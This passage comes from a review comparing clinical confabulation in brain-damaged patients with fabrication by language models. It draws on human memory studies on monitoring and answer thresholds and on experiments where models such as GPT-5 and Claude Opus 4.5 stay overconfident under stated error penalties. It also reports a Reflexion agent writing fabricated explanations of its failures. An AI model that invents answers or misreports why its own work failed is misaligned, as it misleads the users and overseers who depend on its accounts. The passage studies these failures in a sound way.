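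The invented questions are a good test of a general urge to answer, but a poor test of monitoring. "Princess Lolita" probably brings nothing to mind, so a patient can say "I don't know" without rejecting anything. But a patient with decades of working days to draw on will think of something when asked about yesterday. Someone might always say "I don't know" when nothing comes to mind and still be unable to recognise a false memory. Schnider (2003) adds that some confabulators have no memory gap to fill, and some of the patients in the 1996 study stored new information normally.

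The 1996 study did find something like a low threshold, but only in the word-list test. Patients who added more false words also did better on several measures of verbal learning and produced words more fluently. Schnider and colleagues interpreted the false words as a side effect of searching harder, since a patient who reports more of what comes to mind will report more correct words and more false ones. Nahum and colleagues could not confirm this in their larger sample, where no other test score predicted the number of false words.

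### Three accounts of failed checking

Researchers who reject the gap-filling account mostly blame a failure to check what comes to mind, but they disagree about which check fails. A case from *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) helps show how their explanations differ. A retired psychiatrist, in hospital after a ruptured aneurysm, was convinced that she worked there. She repeatedly walked out of therapy sessions because she thought she had to see her patients.

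Morris Moscovitch proposed in 1989 that confabulators have a fault in strategic retrieval, the controlled part of remembering. When an answer doesn't come to mind immediately, a person has to work out what to look for, search for it, and judge whether the result fits. Moscovitch and his colleagues later divided this judgement into two stages. A memory first produces a rapid, preconscious feeling of rightness, which slower, deliberate verification can overrule. On this account, the psychiatrist remembers seeing patients, the memory feels right, and she fails to use what she knows about her age and surroundings to reject it.

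Moscovitch and Melo found support for this in 1997, when they asked patients to recall personal and historical events in response to cue words. Confabulators gave more false details than other patients. In 2006, Asaf Gilboa, Moscovitch and colleagues compared patients who acted on false beliefs with patients who did not. The confabulators made more errors of detail when they retold fairy tales and Bible stories. These stories are not part of anyone's personal past, so it is hard to explain the errors as confusion between periods of the patient's life.

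Marcia Johnson explains confabulation as a failure to judge the source of a memory, including whether a person did something, imagined it or heard about it, and on what occasion. On this account, the psychiatrist may accurately remember a consultation but wrongly place it in this week instead of earlier in her career. To test the idea, Johnson and two colleagues gave source-memory tasks in 1997 to a confabulating patient and to patients who did not confabulate. The confabulating patient's results did not differ from the others', although one case cannot show that poor source memory never contributes to confabulation.

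Schnider's own account concerns a simpler and earlier check, which he calls reality filtering. It registers only whether a memory relates to the present, not which past occasion the memory belongs to. He places it in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the base of the frontal lobes. If the filter fails, any thought that comes to mind feels as if it were about the present. The psychiatrist then has no reason to verify her belief, because the thought of her patients feels current.

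He tests the filter with two runs of a picture task. In the first run, people see a long series of drawings, some of which recur, and say whether each has already appeared. They can rely on familiarity alone, because any picture that looks familiar must be a repeat. Up to an hour later, they see the same drawings in a different order and must count only repeats within the second run. Every drawing now looks familiar, so they must recognise when a familiar picture has not yet appeared in this run.

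The score is the ratio of false alarms to correct recognitions in the second run, minus the same ratio in the first. A patient who correctly recognises 30 repeats in each run and makes 3 false alarms in the first and 18 in the second would score 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5. In Schnider's earlier studies, healthy people and amnesic patients who did not confabulate scored below 0.3, while patients who acted on their confabulations scored 0.3 or more. In the 2012 study, the average score was 0.52 among the ten patients who acted on their confabulations and 0.18 among the other amnesic patients. In 1999, Schnider and Ptak compared six patients who acted on their confabulations with 12 similarly amnesic patients and found that the six had difficulty suppressing memories that did not fit the current context. Relias Media's *A Mechanism of Confabulation Revealed*, a commentary on that study, suggests that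 confabulators may activate too many memories rather than too few.

Nahum and colleagues also gave their patients a task that did not test memory for pictures. The patients saw two faces and had to predict which would have a black disk on its nose. The disk stayed with one face for several trials and then failed to appear there, which meant that it had switched to the other. Patients who acted on their confabulations stuck with the old face after 74% of these failures, compared with 24% for the other patients. Schnider takes this as a clue to how the filter works. An animal that has learned to expect food after a signal must also learn when the food has stopped coming, and monkeys with damage to the same frontal region are slow to do so. The psychiatrist similarly did not change her mind when she found no patients or consulting room.

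These results are strong for the patients who act on their confabulations, but partly because of how the patients were selected. Nahum and colleagues defined that group partly by disorientation, so the close link they found between the filter and disorientation is not fully independent evidence. The filter explains other confabulations less well. Scores on the picture task correlated with false answers about the patients' own lives and whereabouts, but not significantly with false answers to the general-knowledge questions on the same questionnaire.

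| Account | What the check should establish | When it happens | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic retrieval | Whether a memory answers the question and fits what the person knows | After the memory comes to mind, first as a feeling and then by deliberate verification | Confabulators add more false details to events and well-known stories |
| Source monitoring | Where and when the memory originated | During deliberate judgement of the memory | A confabulator did no worse than other patients on source tasks |
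| Reality filtering | Whether the memory concerns the present | Within 200–300 milliseconds, before the person recognises its content | Patients who act on confabulations fail the two-run picture task |

In the two-step model, all three accounts put the fault in the confidence C. They differ over whether the patient could still correct the error by thinking about it. If only deliberate verification is weak, a prompt to check again might help. If the fault comes before recognition, the patient is fully convinced by the false memory and sees nothing to check. The evidence on timing comes from recordings of electrical brain activity in healthy people. Their response to familiar pictures that had not yet appeared in the second run differed from all their other responses at 200–300 milliseconds, while the difference between new and repeated pictures in the first run appeared only at 400–600 milliseconds.

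The Toronto and Geneva groups have not settled which account is better. Schnider's colleagues cite Gilboa's 2006 study as support for the picture task, but also as a sign that the task may not reliably identify confabulators when the severity of patients' amnesia varies. Gilboa's group also used a recognition task in which some items only resembled earlier ones. Schnider's group found that when healthy people noticed such a resemblance, their brains produced a signal with the same timing as the one for reality filtering but the opposite polarity. They concluded that checking a memory's content and checking its relevance to the present are separate processes. If so, the two checks could fail in different patients or in the same one.

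### Errors about facts

Most of this research is about patients' memories of their own lives, whereas language models mainly fabricate facts. Patients confabulate much less about facts. On Dalla Barba's questionnaire, 18 of 19 patients gave false answers about their own lives or whereabouts, but only five did so about general knowledge.

In *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation*, Kan and colleagues (2010) looked directly for a monitoring failure in factual knowledge. They used misleading statements, such as one that Moses took two of every animal onto the Ark. Even healthy people who know it was Noah sometimes accept this statement, because the two names are close enough in meaning that they miss the error. Kan and colleagues varied how close the wrong item was to the right one, from names as close as Moses to unrelated ones. Participants only had to judge each statement, so they did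 not need to work out what to search for in memory.

All groups accepted more errors when the wrong item was similar to the right one. Brain-damaged patients did worse than healthy people on these similar items whether or not they confabulated, but only the confabulators also accepted unusually many unrelated items. Kan and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which two processes check a memory after retrieval. Damage to one process seems to make it hard to reject similar items, while confabulators may also lack a cruder check that would reject unrelated ones.

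This is the closest clinical evidence to fabrication by models, and the gap-filling account does not explain it well. The statement already contains an answer, so the patient has no gap to hide and can reject it without admitting ignorance. But a patient who tends to agree with any statement would also accept more unrelated items. That would reflect T as much as C, since a low threshold in this task means accepting a statement on weak evidence.

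A patient known as M.L. raises a more basic problem for the three checking accounts, which assume that a confabulator has at least tried to remember. *Are brain damaged people who confabulate even trying to remember?* (Jarrett, 2008) describes how Gian Zannino and colleagues studied the 55-year-old after an aneurysm at the front of her brain. They compared her with two patients who had frontal damage but did not confabulate and with five healthy people. Asked an impossible question about the job of the poet Baudelaire's sister, M.L. replied "tailor", while the healthy participants said they did not know. M.L. confabulated as much on easy questions as on hard ones, although a memory fault should cause more trouble when the memory is harder to retrieve.

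M.L. also made strange errors on tasks that didn't require remembering. She added features of her own when copying a simple line drawing, and she gave the origins of words when the researchers asked for definitions. Zannino and colleagues propose that she failed at a higher level, in choosing which mental process a task called for. When asked about the past, she might do something easier than try to recollect it.

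On this view, M.L. answers without consulting her memory, rather than retrieving a false memory and failing to reject it, so she has no evidence on which to base a confidence C. But a general failure to check her own output could also cause errors in both a drawing and an answer. The gap-filling account also predicts her reply about Baudelaire's sister, though not the "I don't know" replies that Nahum and colleagues recorded from most of their patients. A single case shows that this pattern can occur, but not how common it is among confabulators.

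### Whether confabulations flatter the patient

A newer version of the motive-based account focuses on the content of confabulations. Fotopoulou (2005), in *Confabulation*, treated them as motivated memories, and she and her colleagues later reported that they tend to be more pleasant than reality. On this account, patients favour memories that make an unhappy situation seem better, and they need not feel embarrassed or know that they have a gap in their memory. Another group found a similar positive bias in what confabulating patients falsely recalled and recognised.

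Not all confabulations are positive. One patient in the 2012 study believed that he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who both regularly visited him in hospital. Schnider's group also sees no obvious positive bias in patients who act on their confabulations, since these patients mostly try to attend meetings, go to work or look after their families. But such duties can be reassuring to someone who has lost them, so whether a confabulation is judged positive depends partly on what the researcher imagines the patient wants.

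Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, tested whether pleasant material weakens the reality filter. They recorded brain activity in 19 healthy people during a two-run picture task, with half the pictures pleasant and half neutral. The signal they associate with the filter appeared equally for both kinds. Among pictures that had not yet appeared in the second run, participants correctly identified 96.2% of the pleasant ones and 96.7% of the neutral ones.

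This is a weak test of Fotopoulou's account. The healthy participants had working filters and made few errors, so any effect of emotion would have been hard to see. Photographs of attractive landscapes and animals also differ greatly from a patient's wish to be at home or back at work. Liverani and colleagues show that pleasant pictures do not noticeably disturb a healthy filter, but a motive could still influence which memories come to mind in the first place.

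That possibility allows a compromise in which wishes, habits and recent conversations may all determine which false memory a patient produces, while a failed check explains why the patient accepts it. Nahum and colleagues similarly suggest that poor monitoring might make gap-filling easier. The compromise fits both MG's helpful trip with a friend and the unhappy father's funeral plans. It also means that even a well-documented bias towards flattering memories does not show that patients could have recognised those memories as false.

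### Where the damage is

Studies of brain damage can't easily settle the dispute, because the accounts don't predict clearly different sites of damage and patients' damage often isn't confined to one site. Schnider writes that all known patients with small, well-defined lesions who acted on their confabulations had damage to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex or to areas directly connected with it. Dalla Barba and La Corte count more than 20 brain areas in which lesions have accompanied some form of confabulation, and they say that some spontaneous confabulators had no orbitofrontal damage. All 20 patients studied by Triviño and colleagues acted on their confabulations, but only three had had an aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery. Ten had had strokes in the territory of the right middle cerebral artery, which supplies much of the side of the brain.

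The two sides also disagree about the hippocampus, a brain structure needed to form new memories. Dalla Barba and La Corte think that it generates confabulations when it works with distorted information, and that patients who have lost it completely in both hemispheres do not confabulate. They base this on a review of 79 confabulators, none of whom had hippocampal lesions, and on 28 other confabulators outside the review. In their view, the fault lies in temporal consciousness, the ability to place oneself in a personal past, present and future. Schnider replies that extensive hippocampal damage does not prevent confabulation, and cites patients who had both.

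Better scans would not fully resolve this. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018) explain in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* that damage to either the hippocampus or the lower middle part of the frontal lobes is likely to cut connections between the two, so a lesion in one may disturb the other. Ruptured aneurysms leave especially untidy damage, and the metal clip used to stop the bleeding can rule out an MRI scan.

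Even a perfectly mapped lesion would show only that a region matters for avoiding confabulation, not what the region does, and patients with such damage have usually lost other abilities too. Schnider's group has therefore also tested drugs in healthy people. On a very difficult version of the picture task, volunteers made more false alarms after taking L-DOPA, which raises dopamine in the brain, than after taking a drug that blocks dopamine. The same people took both drugs, so differences between people cannot explain the result. But none of these studies varied the penalty for a wrong answer, as experiments on ordinary memory have done to separate monitoring from willingness to answer.

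### Treating confabulation

Triviño and colleagues tested a treatment for confabulation in ten patients, who each had nine sessions over three weeks. In each session, the patients learned 12 items, recalled them immediately and again after a delay, and then heard which answers were right or wrong. Ten other patients spent three weeks on a waiting list. The treated group confabulated less and gave more correct answers, while the waiting group did not improve. Five patients left the waiting group before treatment, and the other five improved after receiving it. Relatives reported that the effects carried over into daily life.

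The trial was small and not randomized. The researchers first assigned patients to the two groups in turn. Because some early control patients had gone home before they could be treated, the researchers later put patients from the city of Granada on the waiting list and those from elsewhere in the treatment group. The therapist also knew each patient's group. Since the waiting group had no comparable sessions, some of the benefit could have come from regular practice and attention instead of the feedback.

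If the effect is real, greater reluctance to answer cannot fully explain it. Being told nine times that their inventions were wrong might have raised the patients' threshold for answering, T, which would explain why they confabulated less. But a higher threshold can only remove answers, and the patients gave more correct ones. They must have learned the material better, searched their memory better or become better at choosing among the memories that came to mind. The treatment targeted all three, so we can't tell from its success which had been impaired.

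Triviño and colleagues think that the original fault lies early, perhaps in selective attention or in the quick detection of conflicts between memories, and that the later, deliberate checks still work. That would explain why patients can be sure of a false memory yet benefit from clear correction. An earlier case suggests that deliberate checking may also need training. Dayus and Van den Broek treated a man who swore and confabulated a lot. They rewarded him for pressing a hand-held clicker whenever he noticed himself swearing, and predicted that better self-monitoring would also reduce his confabulations. He confabulated less after 51 sessions over three months, but with a single patient and no comparison, they could not rule out natural recovery.

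## Memory experiments that separate monitoring from willingness to answer

A confabulating patient who starts to give fewer false answers may have become better at recognising them, or just more reluctant to answer. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, describe a way to tell which, and tried it on healthy students. The students got the same questions twice, once when they had to answer every question and once when they could pass, with money at stake.

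### Three measures from one test

In Koriat and Goldsmith's model of remembering, a person forms a candidate answer and gives it only if their confidence C reaches the threshold T. The model of answering that Kumaran and colleagues use has the same two steps.

When people can withhold answers, measuring their memory takes two scores. Accuracy is the share of the answers they give that are right, and quantity is the share of everything asked about that they get right. A witness who names three of the five people at a scene, and nobody else, has an accuracy of 100% and a quantity of 60%. If the witness also names someone who wasn't there, accuracy falls to 75% and quantity stays at 60%. The two scores are the same when people have to answer everything.

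In the first experiment, 71 students at the University of Haifa took a test of 60 general-knowledge questions, such as who was the first emperor of Rome. Some wrote their own answers and others chose from five options. They first had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and say how likely each answer was to be right. They then retook the test, but could skip any question at no cost. Every right answer earned one shekel, then worth about 50 cents. A wrong answer cost one group of students one shekel and the other group ten.

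The share of right answers in the first phase measures knowledge. Monitoring is how well the confidence ratings from that phase separate right answers from wrong ones. Koriat and Goldsmith estimated each student's threshold by finding the confidence level that best divided the answers the student gave in the second phase from those the student withheld. A single threshold per student accounted for 92% of these decisions. The method relies on students having the same candidate answers in mind in both phases, and only 1.1% of the answers changed.

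### What the payoffs changed

Students who wrote their own answers got 47% of the questions right when they had to answer all of them. When they could pass and lost one shekel for each error, 76% of the answers they gave were right, but the share of all questions they got right fell to 38%. The best confidence threshold for answering is L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for an error in shekels, so it is 50% for a penalty of one shekel and 91% for a penalty of ten.

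| Type of question | Penalty for an error | Best threshold | Estimated threshold | Accuracy when free to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | 1 | 50% | 50% | 76.4% |
| Written answer | 10 | 91% | 80% | 88.1% |
| Five options | 1 | 50% | 71% | 84.4% |
| Five options | 10 | 91% | 88% | 91.1% |

The students with the heavier penalty happened to know more, which at first hid how much their caution had reduced the quantity of their correct answers. After adjusting for this, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the heavier penalty raised accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7% and reduced quantity from 44.6% to 39.1%. Those who wrote their answers still set their thresholds lower than a tenfold penalty warranted. This may be partly because the researchers had promised that nobody would have to pay for a loss, so a student who was already behind could guess without risking any money.

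People lose fewer correct answers by becoming a little more careful than by becoming very careful. Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a person who would get half of all questions right and whose confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If this person answers only when at least 50% confident, accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, while quantity, the share of all questions answered correctly, falls only from 50% to 41%. Raising the threshold to 90% brings accuracy to 95%, but quantity drops to 17%. Their 1994 study had found a similar pattern. Letting people pass raised accuracy by 19 percentage points and lowered quantity by 3. When a single error meant losing all one's winnings, accuracy rose by another 15 points but quantity fell by 13. A quarter of the people under that rule made no errors.

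Money did not help people remember more, and most earlier studies had also found that paying people for right answers does not increase the number they can recall. Koriat and Goldsmith conclude that people make their reports more accurate only by leaving answers out. The incentive explanation of fabrication rests on a similar assumption, that language models would withhold many of the answers they now get wrong if they were rewarded differently.

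Other researchers have proposed calculating the measures with signal detection theory, a statistical method for separating how well people tell two things apart from how readily they choose one of them. This changes the arithmetic but keeps the distinction between monitoring and threshold. *No Special K!* (2007) uses the method in two experiments with questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, in which people lost either a quarter of a point or four points for each error. People can also give a vaguer answer, an option neither experiment offered. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended their framework to this choice and found in preliminary results that people weigh the need to be right against the need to be informative.

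### Questions that mislead

The students' success depended on good monitoring. Koriat and Goldsmith measured discrimination with gamma, a statistic that compares pairs of right and wrong answers that differ in confidence. Gamma is 1 if the right answer always has the higher confidence, and 0 if it does half the time. It averaged 0.87 for written answers and 0.68 for multiple choice. The corresponding AUROCs are at most about 0.93 and 0.84, because AUROC also includes pairs with equal confidence and counts each as half.

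A second experiment was designed around questions on which monitoring would fail. Many people confidently name Sydney as the capital of Australia, for example, and they may name Mozart or Beethoven as the composer of Schubert's "Unfinished Symphony". Thirty students answered 30 of these misleading questions, mixed with 30 ordinary ones and 30 so hard that few people could think of any answer. The penalty for an error equaled the reward for a right answer.

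Gamma was 0.90 for the ordinary questions but only 0.26 for the misleading ones. The students' thresholds were about the same for both, at 68% and 63%. The misleading questions were also harder, so Koriat and Goldsmith assembled a third set by mixing ordinary and very hard questions. The students answered questions in this set correctly about as rarely as the misleading ones.

| | Ordinary questions | Ordinary and very hard questions | Misleading questions |
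|---|---|---|---|
| Right when required to answer | 27.9% | 11.2% | 11.8% |
| Accuracy when free to pass | 75.0% | 63.0% | 21.0% |
| Quantity when free to pass | 22.3% | 8.6% | 7.6% |

The last two columns show the effect of monitoring when knowledge is nearly equal. Being able to pass raised accuracy from 11% to 63% on one set of questions, but only from 12% to 21% on the misleading set. Students lost money on the misleading questions they chose to answer because their accuracy was below 50%. Like the hypothetical Model B, they answered only when confident but were confident about the wrong things. A higher penalty would have made them answer fewer of these questions without making the remaining answers much more reliable.

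The same people monitored well on some questions in a test and badly on others. If language models are similar, it makes little sense to ask whether a model can monitor its answers in general. Koriat and Goldsmith assume that people cannot directly sense whether an answer is correct and instead rely on how confident they feel. In an experiment they cite, Kelley and Lindsay showed people possible answers in advance. Those answers then came to mind more easily, and people became more confident in them whether they were right or wrong.

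The procedure can affect the threshold. In the second experiment, half the students began with the version of the test that let them skip questions. Their average threshold was 56%, compared with 75% for those who had first answered every question and rated their confidence. Thinking about their confidence may make people more careful, so a threshold estimated this way may be higher than the one they use in conversation.

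### Which lesions affect which step

Hebscher, Barkan-Abramski, Goldsmith and colleagues (2016), in *Memory, decision-making, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmpfc)*, used the method with patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex. The patients chose answers to general-knowledge questions and rated how likely each was to be right. They then decided which answers to give and which to withhold to get the best result. The researchers compared the scores with the location of each patient's damage.

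Damage to the subcallosal part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, deep in the lower middle of the frontal lobes, was associated with poor monitoring. Patients whose damage also extended to the posterior orbitofrontal cortex had trouble with control, which is using confidence to make a decision. Patients who were confabulating at the time did worse at both monitoring and control than patients who had never confabulated. Former confabulators still monitored poorly, but their control was intact.

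The result for former confabulators suggests that a patient can stop confabulating without regaining a reliable sense of what is true. McCormick and colleagues, who have seen some patients in the clinic confabulate less over time, raise the same possibility. They ask whether these patients still have the false memories but have learned to mistrust them. However, Hebscher and colleagues compared different people rather than following the same patients as they recovered, so the former confabulators may have had better control all along.

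Poor control also doesn't have to mean a low threshold, since a patient's decisions might instead have little to do with C. The anatomy doesn't fit neatly with Schnider's account either. Schnider places reality filtering in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex and treats it as a check on memories, while Hebscher and colleagues associate damage in much the same area with the decision to answer. These findings could both be right, because the tasks differ and general-knowledge questions don't require patients to judge whether a memory relates to the present.

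### Inventions that become memories

Koriat and Goldsmith required students to guess, but asked the same questions again right away. Maria Zaragoza and her colleagues studied the effects of forced guesses over a longer time. They showed healthy people a film, then asked about events that were not in it and insisted on an answer even when people protested that they didn't know. Some of those people later remembered their inventions as part of the film. The interviewer had in effect set T to zero, which later damaged C. If something similar happens in a language model, pressure to answer could produce a monitoring failure as well as a wrong answer.

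*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) reports a comparable sequence in software agents. The agents use Reflexion, a method in which a language model that fails a task writes a note on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. The model's parameters don't change, so only the notes carry over between attempts. Dixit and colleagues examined logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, attempting 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. The model wrote at least one note in 50 tasks, and in 16 of those the notes had stopped developing, meaning that at least half of the notes after the first nearly copied an earlier one.

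None of the 121 notes for these 16 tasks named the task's object. One task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, and all 14 notes for that task were about a tomato and a microwave. The agent saw the correct instructions at the start of every attempt. Dixit and colleagues count any note that omits the object as a confabulation. This criterion is loose, because a note can omit the object without saying anything false.

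To test whether the notes did harm, the researchers deleted them before each attempt. The agent then solved two of the 16 tasks on the first try, though these had taken seven and eight attempts with notes. It did not solve any of the other 14 within ten attempts. It is unclear whether the notes helped or hurt on those 14, because the paper reports that the 16 tasks took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve but elsewhere counts all of them as unsolved.

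Dixit and colleagues argue that the agent had to make up a reason for its failure because the feedback showed only that it had failed. In programming tasks, where a failed test identifies the fault, notes got stuck in 17% of cases, compared with 32% to 82% in three kinds of task with only pass-or-fail feedback. They then wrote a program to list the failed actions and added this list to the prompt for each new note. The share of notes naming the right object rose from 0% to 86%, although the new prompt also restated the task, which may explain part of the rise. With these notes, the agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than without notes. GPT-4o mini, a somewhat newer model, named the right object in every note under the original method but solved only two tasks.

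Like Zaragoza's witnesses, the agent must produce an explanation whether or not it has one. But nobody measured its confidence or let it write "cause unknown", so the study cannot separate C from T. It does show what can happen when an agent records a guess without marking it as one.

### Whether a model knows its own words

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether models can tell what they made up. Reality monitoring means judging whether something came from outside or from one's own mind. It fits Johnson's account of confabulation as a failure to identify sources, and differs from Schnider's reality filtering. The researchers tested six open-weight models, four versions of Google's Gemma 3 and two of Meta's Llama models. In each trial, the model either received a pair of words and had to repeat the second, or received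 only the first and had to supply the second. It then had to say whether the second word had come from the user or from itself, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

When the question followed each pair directly, all six models recognised their own words every time. They made some mistakes about the user's words, mostly after copying the word wrongly. A second experiment presented all the pairs first and asked about their sources afterwards, as studies of human memory do. In that experiment, the models correctly attributed 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own. They tended to credit the user with their own words, the same kind of error people make with word pairs. One version of Gemma 3 misattributed all its own words in 376 of 400 conversations.

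Telling the models after each judgement whether they had been right brought both figures to about 57%. Each test contained equal numbers of both kinds of word, so overall accuracy hardly changed, going from about 57.4% to 56.6%. On average, feedback changed which answer the models preferred without making them better at telling the sources apart. But the models differed widely, and the smallest began to swap the two answers systematically. In the second experiment, confidence barely distinguished right judgements from wrong ones. Within a conversation, it averaged only 0.001 points higher for right judgements, though this figure combines small effects in opposite directions.

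The experiment tests C in the two-step model but does not test T, because the models had no option to pass. It also concerns words that were still in the conversation, whereas a model that invents a birthday is drawing on its parameters. A model might handle one source well and the other badly.

Šardi and Repovš (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, propose an experiment on long-term knowledge in both people and models. They start from a standard test of false memory in which people study a list of related words, such as "hill", "valley" and "range", and later often remember "mountain", which was not on the list. This test imitates clinical confabulation poorly because, as McCormick and colleagues note, patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage make fewer of these errors than healthy people. Šardi and Repovš plan to use ambiguous or misleading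 cues that people have to check against what they know, and to give models matching prompts. They expect models to confabulate more when a prompt is vague, but the project is a thesis proposal and has no results. The experiment mainly concerns C, and adding an option to pass with a stated penalty would allow it to measure T as well.

### How far the clinical parallel holds

Patients and language models both produce fluent, plausible falsehoods without necessarily intending to deceive. A more useful similarity is that their ability to check an answer can fail separately from their knowledge. Koriat and Goldsmith's students' accuracy differed greatly between two sets of questions they knew equally little about. Fu and colleagues found a similar separation in language models, which learned new facts while their judgements about what they could answer mostly got worse.

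Borrill (2026), in *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV*, makes a much stronger claim, that the likeness between model fabrication and confabulation in Korsakoff's syndrome "is not metaphorical—it is formal". A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and cannot go back to change it. According to Borrill, the patient's brain also produces a memory without checking it against reality. Fabrication would then result from the architecture, not from training. Borrill finds the same pattern in email and cloud storage.

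Borrill supports the claim with a conceptual argument and a table of five properties, but no experiment. Showing that two systems are formally alike requires defining the parts of each and a rule that matches them. The table instead matches verbal descriptions, and it sometimes pairs different kinds of things. For example, it pairs the patient's belief in a memory with the fluent, confident wording of a model's output. Belief is a form of C, but wording is a feature of the text and can be confident when C is low.

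The description of the patients is also doubtful. Borrill says that the patients fill gaps and names hippocampal damage as the root cause. McCormick and colleagues know of no equivalent of confabulation in patients with hippocampal damage, and they link confabulation to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Other researchers dispute the role of the hippocampus. Dalla Barba and La Corte regard the gap-filling account as disproved, while Schnider accepts it for some passing confabulations but not for those that patients act on.

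Generating text token by token, with no way to erase earlier tokens, also does not determine how often a model fabricates. OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini both work this way, yet their error rates on SimpleQA differ widely. A model can abstain before it writes any part of an answer, and a model that reasons in writing can reject an earlier guess in a later sentence.

Three differences limit what we can learn about models from patients. First, a model has no lesion. Patients could check their memories properly before the brain damage, and researchers can compare them with people who still can. A chatbot's closest equivalent to an earlier healthy state is the pretrained model, whose confidence may have been better calibrated. But unlike an aneurysm, post-training is a process that developers can repeat, vary and measure.

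A model also has no memory of learning most of its facts, such as a person's birthday, whereas many confabulations are real memories assigned to the wrong time or place. Explanations of confabulation that depend on when or where a memory arose therefore have no clear counterpart in recall from parameters, though they may apply to what a model has read or written in a conversation. Students who confidently name Sydney as Australia's capital are a closer comparison, because they are answering a factual question and need not remember any event.

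The last difference is how incentives work. Koriat and Goldsmith changed the payoff for a single test, and the students adjusted their thresholds while their knowledge stayed the same. Even in people, the two steps may not be fully independent. In *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Hoven, Brunner and colleagues (2022) cite growing evidence that activity in this region follows both incentives and confidence, and they found that the incentive signals interfere with the confidence signals. In a language model, a reward during training changes the parameters, which could change the model's knowledge, C and T all at once. If a model fabricates less after such training, researchers need to have measured all three separately, before and after, to know what the reward changed.

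## Telling models what a wrong answer costs

If a model monitors its answers well and guesses only because guessing is usually rewarded, telling it that wrong answers lose points should make it abstain more, mainly on questions it would otherwise get wrong. The students Koriat and Goldsmith tested did this on ordinary questions, but not on misleading ones. The test needs no retraining, so several groups have tried it on language models since 2025, with conflicting results.

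A model that never answers scores zero, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. A model that could accurately estimate the probability that each answer was right, and answered only when that probability was above the threshold implied by the penalty, would therefore average zero or better. A score clearly below zero means that the model overestimated how likely its answers were to be right, didn't stick to the threshold, or both.

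### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They asked each question on its own and then with scoring rules for error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reproduces the wording. For a penalty of 3, the rule began "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and added that an abstention would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer. This creates the same incentive as deducting 3 points for an error, but the model doesn't have to work out the threshold. For a penalty of 0, the rule was never to abstain.

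In all but one case, a higher stated threshold led to more abstentions. The table gives each model's average score per question when told the scoring rule. A right answer earned 1 point and an abstention earned 0.

| | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
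| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models would have scored higher by never answering, which Kalai and colleagues call strong overconfidence. But stating the rule did reduce losses. Scores on the questions asked without the rule imply that GPT-5 got about 49% right and 44% wrong, which would have meant a loss of about 3.5 points per question at a penalty of 9. When told the rule, it lost only 1.34. Grok 4's loss fell from about 3.7 points to 1.19, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell only from about 1.8 to 1.50.

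The models therefore raised their thresholds, but not by enough. To break even at a penalty of 9, a model must be right on nine of every ten answers it gives. If its confidence poorly predicts whether it is right, it may be unable to pick out many answers that reliable, and its best policy is then to decline almost every question. The scores can't show whether the models were unaware that their answers were so unreliable or gave answers they had reason to doubt.

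### Why answering twice helped

Kalai and colleagues ran the experiment mainly to find out which kind of test would reward a developer for reducing fabrication. They tested the method in which a model answers twice and abstains if it classifies its two answers as inconsistent.

The method works because invented answers often change from one attempt to the next, as when DeepSeek gave three different birthdays for Kalai. On the bare questions, it cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% and its right answers from 49% to 42%. Ordinary accuracy counts only right answers, so it fell by seven points. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

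The method improved scores at a penalty of 1 whether or not the question mentioned the penalty. Stating the scoring rule gives the model another cue for when to abstain. When the rule was never to abstain, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead, and accuracy rose by one or two points in every model. A developer who adopted this combined method would gain at every penalty, including zero. On tests that don't state the rule, the method has no basis for choosing between guessing and abstaining, so the developer has to accept lower accuracy.

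The method also helped models that had already been told the penalty. At a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, so GPT-5 had been giving some answers that a second attempt would have shown to be doubtful. But a model that answers only once may have no access to what its second answer would have been, so this doesn't prove that GPT-5 failed to use information it had.

### GPT-5-mini's abstentions

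The same paper compares two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues gave both models the SimpleQA questions, first without a scoring rule and then with the rule never to abstain.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
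| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

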